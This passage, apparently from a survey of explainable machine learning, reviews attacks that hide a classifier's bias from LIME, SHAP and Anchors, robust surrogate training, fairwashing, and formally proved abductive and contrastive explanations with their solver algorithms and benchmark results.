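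The default text version of Anchors looks easy to fool, because almost every copy it generates contains the token "UNK". An owner could make the model answer "positive" whenever a text contains both "UNK" and "great", and "negative" whenever it contains "UNK" but not "great". For any review containing "great" that the model calls positive, Anchors would then report great → positive with a precision of essentially 100%, even if the model judges real reviews by entirely different criteria. For tabular data, the difficulty would depend on how the explainer fills in the features that the rule leaves open. If it produces realistic records, a detector would find them harder to distinguish from real ones.

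*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, August 2026) repeats the attack on LIME and SHAP and tests an explainer that needs no artificial samples. The explainer fits a sum of feature scores to answers the model has already given on real data. The sum has to predict the model's answer even after the method hides a random subset of the features, so a feature gets a high score if knowing its value helps predict the answer. Despite the name, the method produces feature scores, not if-then rules.

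Rawal and colleagues built biased models for German credit applications, for COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending) and for crime rates in American communities. Each model used one sensitive feature for its real decisions (gender for credit, race for the other two) and one or two irrelevant features, called foils, on samples. The table gives the percentage of explanations that correctly ranked the sensitive feature first. Each attack was tailored to either LIME or SHAP, and Rule of Thumb explained the same models.

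| Data and number of foils | LIME | Rule of Thumb on the same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb on the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit, 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS, 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
| Communities and crime, 1 | 0.0 | 89.5 | 4.0 | 90.5 |
| Communities and crime, 2 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |

The attack almost always hid the sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP, except for SHAP on COMPAS with two foils. It had little effect on Rule of Thumb, which never sends the model any inputs that the detector could recognise. This is good evidence that Rule of Thumb resists this particular attack, but Rawal and colleagues claim more than that when they call the method "invulnerable". None of the models was designed to fool Rule of Thumb, and each made its real decisions by testing a single feature, which is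 about the easiest behaviour for a sum of feature scores to capture.

An explainer that learns only from real data can't reveal what the model does on altered inputs that fall outside that data. A model of this kind behaves differently on such inputs, so someone who submits one will get behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Training a surrogate for the worst case

The usual way to fit a global surrogate, such as Craven and Shavlik's decision trees, is to minimise its average disagreement with the model on ordinary data,

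mean over x of ℓ(R(x), B(x)),

where B is the black-box model, R is the surrogate and ℓ is a loss that is high when they disagree.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses a small example to show why high fidelity on the original data isn't enough. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. The model predicts "yes" if the second is at least zero, and the surrogate predicts "yes" if the first is. They agree on every input in the data, so fidelity is 100%. If the features later become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%. An attacker can also make the surrogate wrong by moving only the second feature across zero.

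Their method, called ROPE, minimises the disagreement after the worst permitted change to each input:

mean over x of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(R(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ].

Here δ is a change to the input and Δ is the set of permitted changes. Both the surrogate and the model see the changed input, so the surrogate may change its answer as long as the model does too. Lakkaraju and colleagues let δ alter a few features, each by a limited amount. In the example, Δ includes changes to the second feature alone, so the surrogate that watches the first feature scores badly on inputs near zero. They also prove that if the worst-case error is at most e on average, a permitted change to any single feature moves the surrogate's output and the model's by amounts that differ by at most 2e on average. (This result is for numerical outputs.)

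For surrogates with adjustable weights, the method resembles adversarial training. It finds an approximately worst change for each input, adjusts the weights to reduce the disagreement there and repeats. A set of if-then rules has no weights to adjust gradually, so the researchers use a different procedure:

1. They draw k random changes from Δ.
2. For each candidate rule, they take the inputs that match its antecedent and count those for which at least one of the k changes makes the model give a class other than the rule's.
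3. They search for a small set of rules that keeps this count low and covers as many inputs as possible.

Trying random changes is a much weaker test of a rule than searching for changes that break it. If 1% of the permitted changes to an input would break the rule, ten random draws have less than a 10% chance of including one of them.

The second step has another gap, because it checks the antecedent only on the unchanged input. For example, with the rule red ∧ octagonal → stop sign, a small change might make a yield sign "octagonal" in the data. The rule then applies and may disagree with the model, but the procedure doesn't count this case because the original sign didn't match. The procedure also counts a disagreement when a change removes "octagonal" from a stop sign and the model changes its answer accordingly, even though the rule no longer applies.

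Lakkaraju and colleagues accept this approximation because it gives the search problem a structure for which a known algorithm is guaranteed to find a set that scores at least about a quarter as high as the best one. This guarantee applies only after they add a constant to the score to keep it from going negative.

### How the robust rule sets performed

The researchers trained neural networks on records from one place, explained the networks with surrogates, and measured the surrogates' fidelity on records from the same place and from another. The records covered about 31,000 defendants on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The baseline for rules was MUSE, an earlier method that fits a set of rules to the ordinary data. The table shows fidelity in the original place, then in the new one.

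| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| Robust, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| Robust, one rule set per group of similar inputs | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost between 21% and 23% of its fidelity in the new location, while the robust rule sets lost between 3% and 7%. Part of this difference arises because the single robust rule set started lower. On the bail data, it began 11 points below MUSE and finished only two points above it. The version with several rule sets was more faithful than MUSE in both locations, so its robustness didn't reduce fidelity, but it gives the reader more to take in than a single set.

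In a further test on the bail data, the "black box" was a set of rules, so the researchers could compare the explanations with its actual rules. They fitted the surrogates to records from the new place. The single robust set recovered 6.23 of the model's rules on average, compared with 4.39 for MUSE. This suggests that the robust method is better at finding the features the model uses, rather than features correlated with them.

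None of these tests includes an attacker. Records from another state differ only in the ways the two populations differ, and a separate stability test added random noise. The researchers trained for the worst change to each input but did not report fidelity after a search for that change. Even the best surrogate, with a fidelity of 0.77, disagrees with the model on almost a quarter of the new defendants, so an attacker would need little searching to find a disagreement.

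### When the explainer's owner is the adversary

The person who fits a surrogate may want it to mislead. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) builds a bail model that uses race and gender, then explains it with rules that don't. Leaving these features out lowers fidelity only slightly if other features, such as income or home ownership, carry much of the same information. If two features are always equal, as in the earlier example, the misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity.

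The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They changed MUSE so it could exclude unwanted features and favour desired ones. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

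| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but fidelity hardly varied between versions and can't explain such a large difference. In their written reasons, the students also cited the presence or absence of race and gender.

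A test with altered inputs could expose the misleading rules. If an auditor changes only the race in a defendant's record, the model's answer may change, but rules that never mention race will give the same answer as before. The worst-case objective would count this as a disagreement if the permitted changes include race, but an adversary who controls the explainer could exclude race from those changes.

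Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated a similar deception with rule lists. "Fairwashing" is their word for making a model look fairer than it is. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Their program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × (disagreement with the model) + β × (unfairness of the rule list) + λ × (number of rules).

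A higher β makes the explanation look fairer but lowers its fidelity, and λ penalises long lists. After finding the best list, the program removes one of its conditions from the available set and searches again. Repeating this produced 50 lists for each setting, from which a dishonest company could pick the most convenient.

On census data, the model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 that agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. On criminal records, they reduced the apparent unfairness between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which might make an auditor suspicious. They also explained individual decisions. At the highest β, they found a rule list for each rejected woman in their census test that gave her the model's decision and showed no unfairness among similar people.

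High fidelity doesn't rule out this kind of deception, because a few disagreements with the model, concentrated in one group, can change the comparison between groups. Suppose a model approves 360 of 600 men (60%) and 120 of 300 women (40%). A rule list that also approves 30 of the rejected women halves the gap from 20 points to 10. The list still agrees with the model on 870 of 900 people, or 96.7%.

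Later researchers proposed comparing fidelity between groups, according to a review in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). In the example, fidelity is 100% for men and 90% for women, which would look suspicious. The company could then spread the disagreements evenly. If the rule list rejects 30 of the approved men and approves 15 of the rejected women, the gap is again 10 points, but fidelity is now 95% in both groups. An auditor would have to notice that the disagreements with the model all go against men and in favour of women.

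A classifier's owner can mislead people even with explanations that are individually correct. Hinns and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been accepted if she were a man. They found that an auditor usually can't tell whether a company chose an explanation because it suits the company, even with full access to the procedure, because explanations already vary so much with honest choices of method and settings. Their study covered counterfactuals, but Anchors allows a similar choice, since several sets of conditions can pass the 95% threshold for the same decision. An owner who doesn't want to mention gender can report a set that leaves it out.

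## Proved rules and the counterexamples they exclude

Anchors checks a rule against a sample, so an attacker can search for exceptions that the sample missed. If the full model is available and can be written as logical or arithmetic constraints, a solver can instead prove that the model follows the rule everywhere in the input space.

### Explanations that hold everywhere

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, sets out the standard definitions. Let f be the model, v the input to explain and c = f(v) its class. An abductive explanation is a set X of features such that

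for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c,

and no proper subset of X has this property. Keeping these features as they are guarantees the class, and the guarantee fails if any one of them is left out.

A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features such that

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c,

and again no proper subset will do. Changing the features in Y, and only those, can flip the decision.

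A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that forces the model to give some class other than c, whatever values the remaining features take. The values in the set need not come from v.

Under the first definition, every successful attack on v must change at least one feature named in the rule. Suppose an attacker turns v into an input x that the model puts in another class. If x agreed with v on every feature in X, the model would have to give it class c, so x must differ from v on at least one of those features. This holds for any attack method and perturbation budget.

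How useful a proved rule's guarantee is depends on the features. If a rule for a loan decision names three fields of the application, the lender can check just those three against documents, because false entries in the other fields can't change the decision. The guarantee is much weaker for photographs, because an attacker with an L∞ budget can change every pixel a little, including the named ones. If even one named pixel changes by 0.001, the rule no longer applies to the picture.

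Proof can also improve the rules of a model that is already easy to read. Marques-Silva discusses a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one path tests five features, so its rule covers only one combination of their values. The only abductive explanation for the same position has two conditions, an X in the bottom-right and top-right corners, and covers eight combinations. Both rules are faithful, but only the second shows that the other three features don't affect the prediction when those two conditions hold.

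### Waiting for a table

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, worked through a textbook problem, predicting whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. Each input has ten features, but their model consists of five rules that use only four of them:

1. patrons = some ∧ delay ≤ 60 minutes → wait
2. weekend ∧ price ≠ high ∧ delay ≤ 60 minutes → wait
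3. ¬weekend ∧ patrons ≠ some → don't wait
4. delay > 60 minutes → don't wait
5. patrons ≠ some ∧ price = high → don't wait

A customer arrives on a weekday at an expensive French restaurant with some patrons and an estimated delay of 0–10 minutes. Rule 1 gives "wait" for this case. The table shows what happens when a single feature changes.

| Change | New prediction | Condition of rule 1 that fails |
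| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrons: some → none or full | Don't wait | patrons = some |
| Delay: 0–10 → over 60 minutes | Don't wait | delay ≤ 60 |
| Delay: 0–10 → 30–60 minutes | Wait | None |
| Weekday → weekend | Wait | None |
| Price: high → low | Wait | None |
| Any one of the other six features | Wait | None |

Changing either patrons or delay alone can flip the prediction by making a condition of the proved rule false, and no other single feature can flip it. The contrastive explanations are therefore {patrons} and {delay}, and the abductive explanation is {patrons, delay}.

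Rule 1 is slightly more general than the definition of an abductive explanation allows, because that definition fixes each named feature at its current value. Under that definition, the rule would require a delay of 0–10 minutes and would no longer cover the customer if the delay changed to 30–60 minutes, even though the prediction would stay the same. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, solve this by letting a condition list several permitted values.

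They also show that an attacker who has a contrastive explanation may still need to find which changes to its features flip the decision. In their example, a model judges an overweight patient with blood type A to be susceptible to a disease, and one contrastive explanation is {weight, blood type}. There are six ways to change both features, and their description of the model implies that only three flip the decision.

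### Every explanation conflicts with every counterexample

The main theorem of the 2019 paper uses definitions that don't depend on an individual customer. An explanation is any minimal set of conditions that forces the class "wait", and a counterexample is any minimal set that forces "don't wait". The theorem is that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two contain incompatible conditions on the same feature.

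An explanation and a counterexample always conflict. If they did not, some input would satisfy both. The explanation would require the model to give this input the class "wait", and the counterexample would require another class. But a model gives each input exactly one class, so no such input exists.

The restaurant model has two explanations, the antecedents of rules 1 and 2, and three counterexamples, the antecedents of rules 3 to 5. They conflict in all six pairings:

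| | ¬weekend ∧ patrons ≠ some | delay > 60 | patrons ≠ some ∧ price = high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| patrons = some ∧ delay ≤ 60 | Patrons | Delay | Patrons |
| weekend ∧ price ≠ high ∧ delay ≤ 60 | Weekend | Delay | Price |

One can compute the counterexamples from the full set of explanations by picking one condition from each, negating the picked conditions and joining them. Here there are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pick. For example, negating "patrons = some" and "weekend" gives the first counterexample. Three of the six picks contain "delay > 60" and a superfluous condition, which leaves three minimal sets. The same procedure turns the counterexamples back into explanations.

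The counterexamples can also be used to find the nearest input with a different class. Ignatiev and colleagues take the counterexample closest to the original input, set the features it mentions and leave the rest unchanged. The weekday customer already satisfies "¬weekend" and "price = high", so all three counterexamples are one change away. A full restaurant and a delay of over an hour are equally near if distance is the number of changed features, but the full restaurant is nearer if moving from one delay bracket to the next counts as a step.

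They call the result an adversarial example, but the theorem guarantees only that the class changes, and the new class may well be right. For example, most people would give up on a table after hearing that it will take more than an hour. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, likewise treat every contrastive explanation as an adversarial example, and they measure distance by the number of changed features. Under that measure, a change to one feature is small even if it spans the feature's whole range.

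### The same duality for a single input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for one input at a time in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

Suppose a second customer comes on a weekend to a cheap restaurant with some patrons and a short delay, so rules 1 and 2 both apply. The abductive explanations are {patrons, delay} and {weekend, price, delay}. If the model's owner reports only the first, an attacker may try filling the restaurant, but rule 2 still gives "wait". A successful attack has to break every proved rule that applies to the input. The attacker can target {delay}, {patrons, weekend} or {patrons, price}.

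Duality also limits a company's ability to choose explanations that suit it, which it can do with Anchors. The model would have accepted the rejected loan applicant if she were a man, so {gender} is a contrastive explanation on its own, and every abductive explanation of the rejection must include gender. The company can leave gender out only if changing it alone never flips the decision. If gender matters only in combination with income, for example, a proved rule can name income instead.

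### How the solver finds the rules

The algorithm in the 2019 paper builds up explanations and counterexamples together:

1. Start with a candidate rule that has no conditions.
2. Ask the solver whether the candidate guarantees the class. If it does, save it as an explanation and go to step 4.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input that satisfies the candidate but gets another class. Drop feature values from this input one at a time, as long as the rest still force that class. Add what remains to the list of counterexamples.
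4. Find the smallest new set of conditions that conflicts with every counterexample on the list, and make it the next candidate. Stop when there is none.

On the restaurant model, a run could go like this:

| Candidate | Exception found by the solver | What the algorithm records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conditions | A delay of over an hour | Counterexample: delay > 60 |
| delay ≤ 60 | A full, cheap restaurant on a weekday | Counterexample: ¬weekend ∧ patrons ≠ some |
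| delay ≤ 60 ∧ patrons = some | None | Explanation |
| delay ≤ 60 ∧ weekend | A full, expensive restaurant | Counterexample: patrons ≠ some ∧ price = high |
| delay ≤ 60 ∧ weekend ∧ price ≠ high | None | Explanation |

The algorithm generates counterexamples only as it needs them, as *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) had already done for general problems of logical explanation. It can still be very slow, because each solver call and the search for the smallest set in step 4 are NP-hard in general. In the worst case, the algorithm must also list every explanation and every counterexample, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

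Finding one minimal rule for one input takes much less computation. The simplest method starts with all the features of the input and tries to drop each in turn, which takes one solver call per feature. This takes polynomial time for decision trees and some other simple models. The resulting rule is minimal, meaning that no condition can be dropped, but a different rule might be shorter. Finding the shortest rule is NP-complete even for decision trees, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). For ordinary neural networks, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does.

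These worst cases need not occur in practice. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing the contrastive examples and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for a shortest explanation directly.

### Fives and sixes

Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the theorem in 2019 on neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 6. They turned every pixel black or white and let the solver vary only a small patch, which had 20 pixels in the picture of a 5 and seven in the picture of a 6.

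For the 5, the solver found 20 explanations with one pixel each. As long as any one of these pixels is black, the network classifies the picture as a 5, whatever the other 19 are. By the theorem, a counterexample must conflict with all 20 explanations, so it must make all 20 pixels white. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill the patch, this was indeed the only one that changed the classification, and the network classified the resulting picture as a 6. For the picture of the 6, there were seven single-pixel explanations and one counterexample, which made all seven pixels black.

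This is a neat illustration, but it provides very little evidence about scale. The pictures have 784 pixels, and the researchers restricted the search to patches because there would otherwise have been too many explanations and counterexamples. A rule such as "this pixel is black, therefore 5" holds only while the 764 pixels outside the patch stay unchanged, so an attacker can get around it by changing one of those. The researchers also chose patches that they expected to be crucial. Turning 20 pixels white in the right place may complete the loop of a real 6, and in that case the network made no mistake.

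### Long rules and wrong classes

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, earlier explained classifications of whole digit images. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and again distinguished only two digits. A minimal rule took about 53 seconds to compute and included an average of 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The search for a shortest rule never finished within an hour.

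A rule with 500 conditions is too long for anyone to read, and it rules out only attacks that change none of those 500 pixels. The pixels in the rule also depend on the order in which the method tries to drop them. When the method started at the top left, the rule kept the bottom of the picture. When it started far from the centre, it produced quite a different rule, though both rules were proved.

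On tables with 9 to 32 features, the minimal rules were shorter in absolute terms but still used 60% of the features on average. For some records, no feature could be removed, so the rule included every feature and covered no other record.

Rules can be shorter if they are proved for fewer inputs. *FAME* (2026), for example, requires a rule to hold only within a limited neighbourhood of the input. Létoffé and colleagues describe a version that applies the same definitions to a recorded sample of the model's answers. This makes a rule fast to check, but the guarantee covers only the inputs in the sample, which are unlikely to include an attacker's input.

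A short rule that holds for all concept scores may be false of the object shown to the model. Suppose a solver proves red ∧ octagonal → stop sign for every possible set of scores in a bottleneck model. The attacked yield sign from the first section still satisfies this rule. As the theorem requires, the attacker had to change the score of a feature named in the rule, but did so by altering pixels, without changing the sign's shape. To rule out this attack, the solver would also have to reason about the concept detectors, and the features in the rule would then be pixels.

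A proved rule can help an attacker who wants the classifier to output the class the rule guarantees. If the solver has proved that a certain income and a clean payment record guarantee approval, a dishonest applicant needs to fake only those two things.

### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) turns this kind of recipe into a type of explanation, the "conjunctive counterfactual explanation". It lists the features to change, with their new values, and the features to keep, and it guarantees the new class whatever values the remaining features take. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that one changed input gets another class, with every other feature held fixed.

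In their example, a model gives class 1 if (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ is true, so the input (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. One counterfactual is to change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, which gives class 1 for either value of x₃. Another is to change x₃ to 1, which gives class 1 for any values of x₁ and x₂. For the weekday customer at the restaurant, the counterfactuals are the same three counterexamples. One is to make the restaurant full and keep the day a weekday, with the price allowed to take any value.

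The method first finds a contrastive explanation and a changed input that demonstrates it. It then computes an abductive explanation for the changed input, which shows which unchanged features must keep their values. The abductive explanation always includes every changed feature. If it left one out, the attacker could restore that feature to its original value and still get the new class, so the contrastive explanation would not have been minimal.

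The researchers tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average. The models were decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The table gives means, with medians in brackets where the paper reports them.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in an abductive explanation | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
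| Features to change | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features to keep | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Seconds per counterfactual | 2.1 (0.5) | 0.31 (0.08) |

Every run finished within the five-minute limit. An alternative method, based on a well-known philosophical account of counterfactuals, has to list all the nearest inputs with a different class. On the tree ensembles, it ran out of time on 428 predictions, and in one case that finished, it listed 17,697 inputs.

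For a typical prediction, changing one feature was enough to flip the class, although the new value was allowed to be anywhere in the feature's range. The proved rules therefore did not make these models hard to attack. They showed only that an attack had to change at least one of the features they named, which was rather vague for the neural networks, where the typical rule named 15 features. In 21.8% of the neural-network cases, the counterfactual left no feature free and so covered only a single input.

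The solver can also show that a suggested change is unnecessary. DiCE, a popular program that searches for counterfactuals without proof, changed slightly more features on average (2.3 on the tree ensembles). The researchers computed an abductive explanation for each input that DiCE returned. In 22.6% of the tree-ensemble cases, the explanation omitted at least one of the changed features, so the new class did not depend on that change.

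The neural-network proofs have one small gap. The solver counted the class as changed only if another class's score was ahead by at least 0.0001, so an input on which another class wins by less than that could be an exception to a "proved" rule. An attacker who knows the margin could look for such an input.

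## Proved rules that hold only near one input

A solver can prove that a rule holds for every possible input only if the network is very small. The limit was about 20 hidden neurons when *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proposed a way around it. Most of these neurons are ReLUs, which have two states: they output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If any input is allowed, nearly every ReLU can be in either state. A solver may have to check 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of states for 20 neurons, and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good solvers skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard and the worst case does occur.

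Huang and Marques-Silva prove rules only for inputs within a distance ε of the one they explain. They restrict the distance because many ReLUs cannot change state when each input value can move only a little, so the solver has far fewer cases to check. An attacker's perturbation budget is also a distance, so one can compare it directly with ε.

### Fixed features and a limit on the rest

As before, f is the model, v is the input to explain and c is its class. A distance-restricted explanation is a set X of features such that

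for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = c,

and no proper subset of X has this property. Without the condition on distance, this is the definition of an abductive explanation from the previous section. The duality with contrastive explanations holds here too.

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features. The model outputs class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1. With no limit on distance, the explanation needs all three features, because a large enough change to any one of them flips the class. If the changes may add up to at most 1, the explanation needs only x₁. Moving x₁ to 0 or 2 still flips the class, but if x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise only from 2 to 3, and it would have to exceed 4 to flip the class.

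Any successful attack within ε must change at least one feature in the explanation X. If X is empty, no attack within ε can succeed, and the model is "locally robust" at that input. For an attacker who may change every pixel slightly, the proof rules out an attack only in this case, where the explanation lists no features.

### One verifier call per feature

A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within ε of v gets another class, or to find one that does. Huang and Marques-Silva use it to build explanations. The verifier only has to let them hold chosen features at their original values. The deletion algorithm works as follows:

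1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any input within ε now gets another class.
3. If one does, fix the feature again. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat with the next feature until each has had one test.

Features that pass a test stay free to vary during later tests, so each proof covers joint changes. Testing each feature separately and then freeing all that passed would be a mistake, because changing two features together can flip the class even when changing either one alone cannot.

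The stop sign from the section on concept attacks can serve as a worked example. Its scores were 0.90 for red, 0.55 for octagonal, 0.80 for lettered and 0.45 for triangular, and the model chose "stop sign" whenever

4 × red + 4 × octagonal + 2 × lettered − 3 × triangular − 4

was positive. On the clean picture the sum is 2.05. Treat the four scores as the inputs, and let each change by at most ε = 0.3. The worst change lowers the first three scores and raises the last, so each free feature can reduce the sum by 0.3 times the size of its weight.

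| Feature under test | Free during the test | Lowest possible sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Red | 2.05 − 1.2 = 0.85 | Stays free |
| Octagonal | Red, octagonal | 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35 | Fixed again |
| Lettered | Red, lettered | 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 | Stays free |
| Triangular | Red, lettered, triangular | 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.65 | Fixed again |

The explanation is {octagonal, triangular}. The model outputs "stop sign" as long as these two scores keep their values and the other two change by at most 0.3. Testing the features in the opposite order gives {red, octagonal}, an equally valid explanation.

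For a real network, the lowest possible sum is hard to compute, so the verifier calculates a lower bound on the lead of the predicted class over its rivals. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it isn't, the verifier picks a ReLU that could be in either state and bounds each state as a separate problem. Meanwhile, it searches for an input that flips the class.

Each split can double the work, so verifiers need a time limit. If a feature's test runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva fix that feature again, as they do when the verifier finds an attack. The resulting rule is still true, but it may include unnecessary features.

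### What a larger ε does to the rule

The same algorithm, with the features in the same order, gives these explanations for the stop sign at different values of ε:

| ε | Features in the explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.2 | Triangular |
| 0.3 | Octagonal, triangular |
| 0.5 | Octagonal, lettered, triangular |
| 1.0 | Red, octagonal, triangular |

At ε = 1 the rule covers every possible set of scores, since all scores lie between 0 and 1. A set of features that is sufficient for a large ε is also sufficient for any smaller one, so the shortest possible explanation never gets shorter as ε grows. Individual features can still enter or leave the explanation. For instance, "red" is absent at ε = 0.5 but required at ε = 1.

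A rule may therefore be short only because ε was small. At ε = 0.2, the whole explanation for "stop sign" is that the triangular score is 0.45, which would badly mislead a reader who didn't know about the limit on the other scores.

An attacker who can change features by more than ε can make the rule fail without touching the fixed features. Suppose the rule was proved for ε = 0.3, and an attacker lowers "red" and "lettered" by 0.35 each. The sum drops by 2.1, to −0.05, and the model no longer outputs "stop sign", although "octagonal" and "triangular" have not changed. The proof is still correct, because it covers only changes of up to 0.3. But if the developer published the rule without ε, users would see the rule fail.

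### How large a network the proofs can handle

Huang and Marques-Silva tested their algorithm on 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, 15 times the earlier limit, but only five inputs, so one explanation takes five calls to the verifier. They used ε values of 0.05 and 0.1 and allowed up to 80 minutes per call.

A picture has hundreds of pixels, so explaining its classification takes many more calls. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that speeds this up. FaVeX tests features in batches where that saves calls, and otherwise one at a time. It can also reuse the splits from the previous proof attempt. To look for an attack, it starts from the most promising input in the last search and varies only the newly freed features. On road signs, with a network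 of 100 hidden neurons, FaVeX cut the average time per explanation from 688 seconds for one-at-a-time testing to 30 seconds.

The table shows their results for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels.

| Activations in the network | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
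| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The budgets differ between rows, so the growth in the explanations isn't due to network size alone. The last row is an average over only three pictures. Its network has 17 million parameters, and its developers trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.2. A rule that fixes 457 pixels covers 58% of the picture, so it is about as unwieldy as the rules that solvers proved for tiny networks over the whole input space.

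The two larger networks also needed a new kind of explanation. With the standard algorithm and a limit of 60 seconds per call, the verifier found no attack on either network, so every pixel in the explanation was there because a test had run out of time, without showing whether the pixel mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead mark such a pixel as "unknown" and let it vary in later tests, which makes attacks easier to find. For the largest network, the explanations contained 207 pixels for which the verifier found an attack and 249 unknown ones, and took 74 minutes to compute instead of about four hours.

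The guarantee holds only if both groups are fixed. The first group is more informative, but an attack found this way doesn't prove that the freed pixel is necessary, because the attack may also depend on the unknown pixels. In an example with nine features, the standard algorithm proved that the eighth feature could vary safely, while the new algorithm found an attack when it freed that feature.

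The order of the tests also has a large effect on the size of the explanations. On road signs, with the same network of 20 hidden neurons and the same ε, one published ordering gave proved explanations of 737 features on average and another gave 352.

### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

*FAME* removes much of the dependence on order by freeing whole batches of pixels at once. It computes how far each wrong class is from overtaking the correct one, and the most that each pixel could contribute to closing that gap. In one of its examples, two wrong classes have gaps of 10 and 20. Three features would use up at most 2, 7 and 3 of the first gap and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. The method ranks each feature by the larger of its two shares, which is 40% for the first, 70% for the second and 30% for the third. It frees the third feature, which has the lowest share, and then the first. Together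 they use at most 5 of the first gap and 11 of the second. Adding the second feature could bring the total for the first gap to 12, which exceeds 10, so that feature stays fixed.

These calculations use bounds that are quick to compute but loose, so they can miss pixels that are safe to free. After each batch, the method tightens the bounds and repeats the calculations. An exact verifier can then test the remaining pixels. The table compares this method with VeriX+, an earlier one that uses an exact verifier throughout. Each entry gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time taken.

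| Network | VeriX+ | *FAME* alone | *FAME*, then VeriX+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The quick method alone sometimes gives a shorter explanation than VeriX+, whose explanations are minimal but not necessarily the shortest. The claim that explanations consistently got shorter is wrong for the fully connected road-sign network, where they got longer. The networks are also small, and the fully connected ones have just 20 hidden neurons.

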